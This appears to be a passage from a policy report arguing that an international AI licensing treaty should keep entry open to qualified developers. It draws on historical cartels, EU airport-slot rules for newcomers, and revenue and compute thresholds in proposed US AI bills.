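| American trunk airlines | The Civil Aeronautics Board | The Board | Fares (set with the Board), some flight cuts | Rejected applicants, against the Board | They flew within one state, until Congress changed the law | 40 years |
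| Uranium producers | Nobody | A small secretariat and Canadian export controls | Prices, quotas, bids | Buyers, though governments withheld evidence | New mines got quotas | About 3 years |
| ICI and DuPont | Both companies, through exclusive licences | Each other | Territories | The US government | A court ordered licences | About 50 years, in successive agreements |
| GE and Krupp | GE, through patents | A jointly funded bureau, with fines | Prices, later territories | The US government | Krupp's dealers charged less, until GE's subsidiary bought them out | 12 years |
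| American car makers (alleged) | Nobody | A trade association committee | When to offer exhaust devices | The US government; states and cities lost | Other companies built similar devices | 14 years |
| European car makers | Nobody | Each other, at technical meetings | Tank sizes, refill distances | The European Commission | No outsider played a part | 5 years |

In the three longest-lasting arrangements, and in GE and Krupp's, a newcomer needed a legal right that somebody else controlled: a treaty right to fly a route, a federal certificate or a patent licence. The uranium producers could not withhold any such right from a company with its own ore, and their cartel was the shortest. The American car makers are the exception. Their pool lasted 14 years without any control over entry, probably because starting a car company cost too much.

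Outsiders usually got in where the group's authority ended. IATA could not bind charter airlines, the Board did not control flights within California, and the car makers could not stop another company from showing a working device to the state's regulators. ICI and DuPont were the exception, since it took a court order to open their patents.

No customer's claim for damages ended any of these arrangements while it was running. Westinghouse sued more than a year after Canada had withdrawn its minimum uranium prices. An AI treaty needs rules that keep entry open from the start, because lawsuits would come too late.

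The number of members explains little about how long a cartel lasted. Two chemical companies kept their agreement going for half a century, but dozens of airlines, backed by governments, kept theirs going for longer. Seven cases, all of which ended up in public records, cannot support finer distinctions.

### Where AI differs

Fast technical change makes a price agreement harder to keep but makes delay a stronger barrier to entry. Trans World could wait eight years for a hearing on Denver because people still wanted to fly there. Free open models can catch up within months, so a newcomer that waited nine months for a licence might find that they already matched its own model.

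Published models could limit the club's prices, as charter airlines limited IATA's fares. Governments cannot recall downloaded copies, but they can stop licensed companies from offering these models and prevent the release of new ones, which would gradually remove this competition.

Rival governments matter more than they did in aviation, because a foreign airline must land before it can serve a country's passengers, whereas a foreign model needs only an internet connection. If the club turned away capable developers, some might move to a country outside the treaty where no regulator would test their models. Governments could also misuse the treaty against each other, and Trager and colleagues warn that states may try to use a monitoring organisation to get access to other countries' laboratory technology.

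The most important difference is the danger a new entrant adds. A new uranium mine mainly threatened its competitors' profits, but a new frontier developer is one more laboratory from which a dangerous model could escape. Suppose each licensee independently has a 1 percent chance of a serious accident each year. The chance of at least one accident is then 4.9 percent with five licensees and 9.6 percent with ten. If a stricter standard cut each licensee's chance to 0.4 percent, the chance of at least one accident would fall to 2 percent with five licensees and 3.9 percent with ten. Ten licensees under the stricter standard would therefore be safer than five under the old one, but limiting the number to five would reduce the risk further. Governments would have to decide whether that further reduction justifies a closed market.

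### Rules for getting a licence

The treaty should entitle every applicant that meets the safety and security requirements to a licence, with no cap on numbers, and bar the regulator from asking whether the market needs another developer. Regulators used that question to keep new trunk airlines out for forty years. The treaty could adopt wording from Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals for governments, which proposes that a regulator should hold all models of equivalent capability to the same standards and should not favour or penalise a developer on grounds unrelated to its models' test results and dangerous capabilities.

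Under Trager and colleagues' scheme, a country could earn its certificate while licensing only its own favoured company, so equal treatment of applicants should be added as a condition of the certificate. Trager and colleagues suggest that the certifying organisation could monitor firms directly for countries that want this, which would help a capable developer whose government has no AI regulator.

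**A deadline for decisions.** The regulator should have to grant a licence or explain its refusal in writing within, say, 90 days. The Civil Aeronautics Board refused for years to hear route cases, which left applicants with no decision to appeal. If the regulator misses the deadline, the applicant should be able to ask a court to order a decision. A missed deadline should not count as approval, since an overworked regulator could then license a dangerous developer by accident.

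The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, offers a useful template for the reasons a regulator should give when it rejects an applicant. It would let the commerce secretary suspend an AI model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. A rejected applicant should likewise get a list of what it would have to change. The bill would make the government justify a suspension, but a licence applicant should have to show that it meets the standard. A regulator that can suspend models quickly can also grant licences more readily.

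A shortage of approved inspectors can also cause delays. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter amuse on X, argues that such a shortage could have the same effect as a ban, and gives a hypothetical example of three inspection firms with nine-month waits. The deadline should therefore include time spent waiting for an inspector, and the regulator should do the inspection itself if no approved firm is free.

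**Incumbents should not have a veto over new entrants.** Any IATA member could block a fare, passenger airlines opposed all fourteen air freight applications in 1946, and contracts like ICI's and DuPont's could require a partner's consent before anyone else got a licence. AI licensees may know better than the regulator how a training method can fail, so they should be able to submit safety evidence about an applicant, but not vote on the application. The applicant should be able to see the evidence and answer it.

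**An independent appeal.** Courts sometimes corrected the Civil Aeronautics Board, but one case about nonstop routes was still unresolved ten years after it began. An appeal needs its own deadline and reviewers cleared to see classified tests. At least some reviewers should come from countries other than the one that refused the licence. The refusal should stay in force during the appeal, so that a developer cannot train a dangerous model while it waits.

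AI licences should run for a fixed term, perhaps five years, and a licensee that wants to renew should have to pass the same test as a new applicant. The 1938 airline law instead excused existing airlines from the test that newcomers faced. Very short terms would be a mistake, because a licensee that expects to lose its licence soon has less reason to avoid accidents. A company that buys a licensee should have to qualify for its own licence.

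**A limit on mergers.** The trunk airlines dwindled in number and were not replaced, and GE's subsidiary bought out Krupp's American dealers. A treaty should require licensees to get approval from competition authorities before buying another licensee or an applicant. This rule would matter even if licences were unlimited, because a few companies could still buy up most of the experienced researchers and the chips.

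### Rules for licensed competitors

**Safety reporting should not spread commercial data among licensees.** The European car makers learned each other's plans at technical meetings. AI licensees should send safety reports to the regulator's safety staff, who should not pass on anything about prices, customers, release dates or planned computing power. Anthropic would similarly forbid outside evaluators to disclose a model's architecture, cost or size. When licensees do meet, a competition official should attend, keep minutes, and be able to stop the discussion.

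Another of Anthropic's proposals, that developers report distillation attacks to the government and to each other, would need this wall. In a distillation attack, somebody copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Sharing reports could help stop theft, but distillation is also one way for a newcomer to catch up. If licensees shared a list of suspects, they could all refuse to serve anyone on it. Developers should report only to the regulator, which could warn the others about the method of attack.

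**Antitrust law in force, and no state defences.** The treaty should keep competition law in force except for limits that the regulator sets. Members should also waive the defences that protected OPEC's members and the Chinese vitamin exporters. Otherwise, private licensees could face trial while a state-owned one escaped, as happened in the Canadian uranium case. Anthropic argues in its framework that complying with federal AI rules should not by itself give a developer immunity under state law. The same principle would suit a treaty's competition clause.

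### What happened when the EU reserved airport slots for newcomers

Governments that chose a cap might try to help newcomers by reserving places for them. The EU has long done this at crowded airports, where an airline needs a slot, which is permission to land or take off at a set time. According to the Florence School of Regulation's *Navigating towards a more efficient airport slots allocation regime in Europe*, an airline keeps its slots for the next equivalent season if it uses them at least 80 percent of the time. Slots it loses go into a pool. Under *Council Regulation (EEC) No 95/93*, half of the pool goes first to new entrants, unless they ask for less.

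The European Commission's *Annexes 12-21 to the Impact Assessment* (2012) reports how this worked in the late 2000s. The pool's share of all slots in this table is what remains after subtracting the slots that airlines kept by historic right or, at the London airports, bought from each other:

| Airport | Newcomers' share of the pool | Pool's share of all slots | Newcomers' share of all slots |
|---|---|---|---|
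| London Heathrow | 48.4% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| London Gatwick | 18.2% | 11.5% | 2.1% |
| Palma de Mallorca | 6.3% | 25.9% | 1.6% |

At Heathrow, newcomers got almost all of the half of the slot pool reserved for them, but only 0.4 percent of all slots, because few slots came free. At Palma they got a small share of the pool, but their share of all slots was four times as large as at Heathrow. Few airlines applied as newcomers at Palma because they could often get slots without using the newcomer rule. If a club of ten AI licensees freed places at Heathrow's rate and gave half of them to newcomers, one newcomer would get in about every 22 years.

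The slots that did come free were often poor ones. The Brazilian airline TAM used the rule in 2006 to start a flight from São Paulo to Heathrow in competition with British Airways. It got daily slots, but they required its flights to leave Brazil around midnight and reach London after 1 p.m., later than TAM's other flights to Europe. At Gatwick, many newcomers' requests failed partly because the slots were useful only together. An airline planning three flights a day did not want the afternoon slots without the morning ones. A reserved AI licence would likewise be useless to a developer that could not get chips.

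The rule also limits how far a newcomer can grow. Its main definition of a newcomer, in the regulation as consolidated by the European Union (2021), covers an airline that would hold fewer than five slots at the airport that day, enough for two return flights. After that, the airline must compete with the incumbents for the rest of the pool. From 2002 to 2010, airlines at Paris Orly other than easyJet and the Air France group received, on average, enough new slots for 2.2 flights a day. EasyJet, which was challenging Air France, received 14 percent of the new slots, while 29 percent went to airlines that later stopped flying. These figures cover all newly allocated slots, not only those reserved for newcomers, but they suggest that giving many airlines small shares seldom creates a strong competitor.

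The airports' trade body ACI Europe says the EU temporarily broadened the definition of a newcomer during the pandemic because established airlines might otherwise have strengthened their hold on slots. AAUCA's *ACI Europe calls for the update of the EU Regulation* reports that it also complains of groups that own several airlines abusing the rule. ACI Europe is not neutral, since it wants airports to have more say over slots, but the complaint is plausible. An AI reserve should count a developer together with its parent and sister companies, so that a large group cannot qualify as a newcomer through a subsidiary.

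A treaty that licensed every qualified developer would not need to reserve licences for new entrants. It could still reserve scarce resources for them, such as appointments for government safety tests or time on publicly funded computers.

### Where a size threshold helps and where it hurts

Governments could also exempt small firms from the rules. In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had shown members of Congress a draft federal bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the draft as a legislative version of Anthropic's June framework. The bill remains private, but the framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

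Stigler's theory suggests that an established company will ask for rules that burden newcomers, and this threshold does the opposite. But the bill is also fairly light on Anthropic. It does not require a licence, and to stop a model the government would have to persuade a federal judge that it posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

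Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for a high spending threshold, which would spare start-ups, reduce the pressure towards concentration, and focus scarce regulators on the largest developers. They prefer a threshold based on spending to one based on computing power because developers could keep a model just below a computing threshold. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in 2024, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly used less than 10²⁶ operations, a commonly proposed threshold.

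A company can also stay just below a revenue threshold. Suppose a developer keeps 20 percent of its revenue as profit, and the rules cost it $30 million a year once revenue passes $500 million. Its profit is $100 million just below the threshold and $70 million just above, and does not return to $100 million until revenue reaches $650 million. A developer that doubles its revenue every year would grow from $500 million to $650 million in under five months, so the threshold would hardly affect it. One that grows 10 percent a year would need almost three years, and might decide to stay small. This happens in France, where labour law adds duties when a firm reaches 50 employees, and the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found an unusual number of firms just below that size.

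The threshold is less likely to hold back frontier developers than firms that build cheaper, specialised models. A company that wants to compete at the frontier will probably spend more than $1 billion a year on research before it earns much revenue, so a $30 million cost is small by comparison.

The FRONTIER Act would spread its duties over three levels. It covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the two higher levels depend on revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

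| | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published safety plan, yearly audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing review by a licensed outside body |

A newcomer that trained a model of that size, spent $400 million a year and earned $20 million would count as large under this bill but would be exempt under Anthropic's framework. The bill's deadlines could also hurt newcomers. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), companies that already qualify as large would have a year after the law passes to publish a safety plan and hire an auditor, while a company that first qualifies later would have only 90 days. The Commerce Department would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them but not lower them. This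 would protect small firms from a regulator that wanted to cover them, but only Congress could respond if dangerous models became cheap to train.

For this reason the regulator should give every model with dangerous capabilities the same safety test, whatever the size of its developer. Size should determine only how much a developer pays and how much paperwork it files. Anthropic suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund. Large licensees could pay into that fund in proportion to their revenue above a threshold, so a company that had just crossed the threshold would owe almost nothing. The fund could also pay for a newcomer's first tests.

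### What open entry costs safety

Each new licensee is another laboratory for the regulator to inspect and another target for thieves. But several of the rules above neither admit developers that fail the safety standard nor weaken any safety check. Written reasons, a deadline without automatic approval, and the ban on incumbent vetoes all leave the safety decision with the regulator. Applying competition law to prices does not change safety limits. Expiring licences improve control because the regulator can test every developer again. The wall between safety and commercial data probably helps too, since developers will report faults more frankly if their rivals cannot see the reports. It must not slow urgent warnings, so the regulator should be able to send those at once and let the competition official review them afterwards.

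Allowing appeals creates a small risk that reviewers will overrule a regulator that was right to refuse a licence. Merger limits could also reduce safety somewhat if a failing developer's only capable buyer is a competitor. When one of the airlines at Orly failed, it left behind slots, but a failed AI developer would leave behind a trained model that its creditors might want to sell. Every licensee should therefore have to set aside money and agree on a plan for securing or deleting its models if it closes. The competition authorities could then allow a rival to rescue a developer only when that plan was not enough.

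Choosing a standard over a cap has the largest drawback, because it lets in more developers, and more developers may race harder. Reserving places for newcomers could have the same drawback if it led the regulator to accept weaker applicants. In Gan's model, though, a common limit on pace reduced the danger far more than removing a competitor did. A regulator worried about a race should therefore limit the pace of every licensee, including newcomers, without capping the number of licensees.

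The form of that limit would then determine whether newcomers can catch up. Suppose the leader trains its models with 10 units of computing power and a newcomer uses 1. If the regulator orders everyone to cut by half, the leader keeps 5 units and the newcomer 0.5, so the leader stays ten times larger. If it instead caps each developer at 4 units, their total falls from 11 units to at most 8, and the newcomer can grow until it matches the leader.
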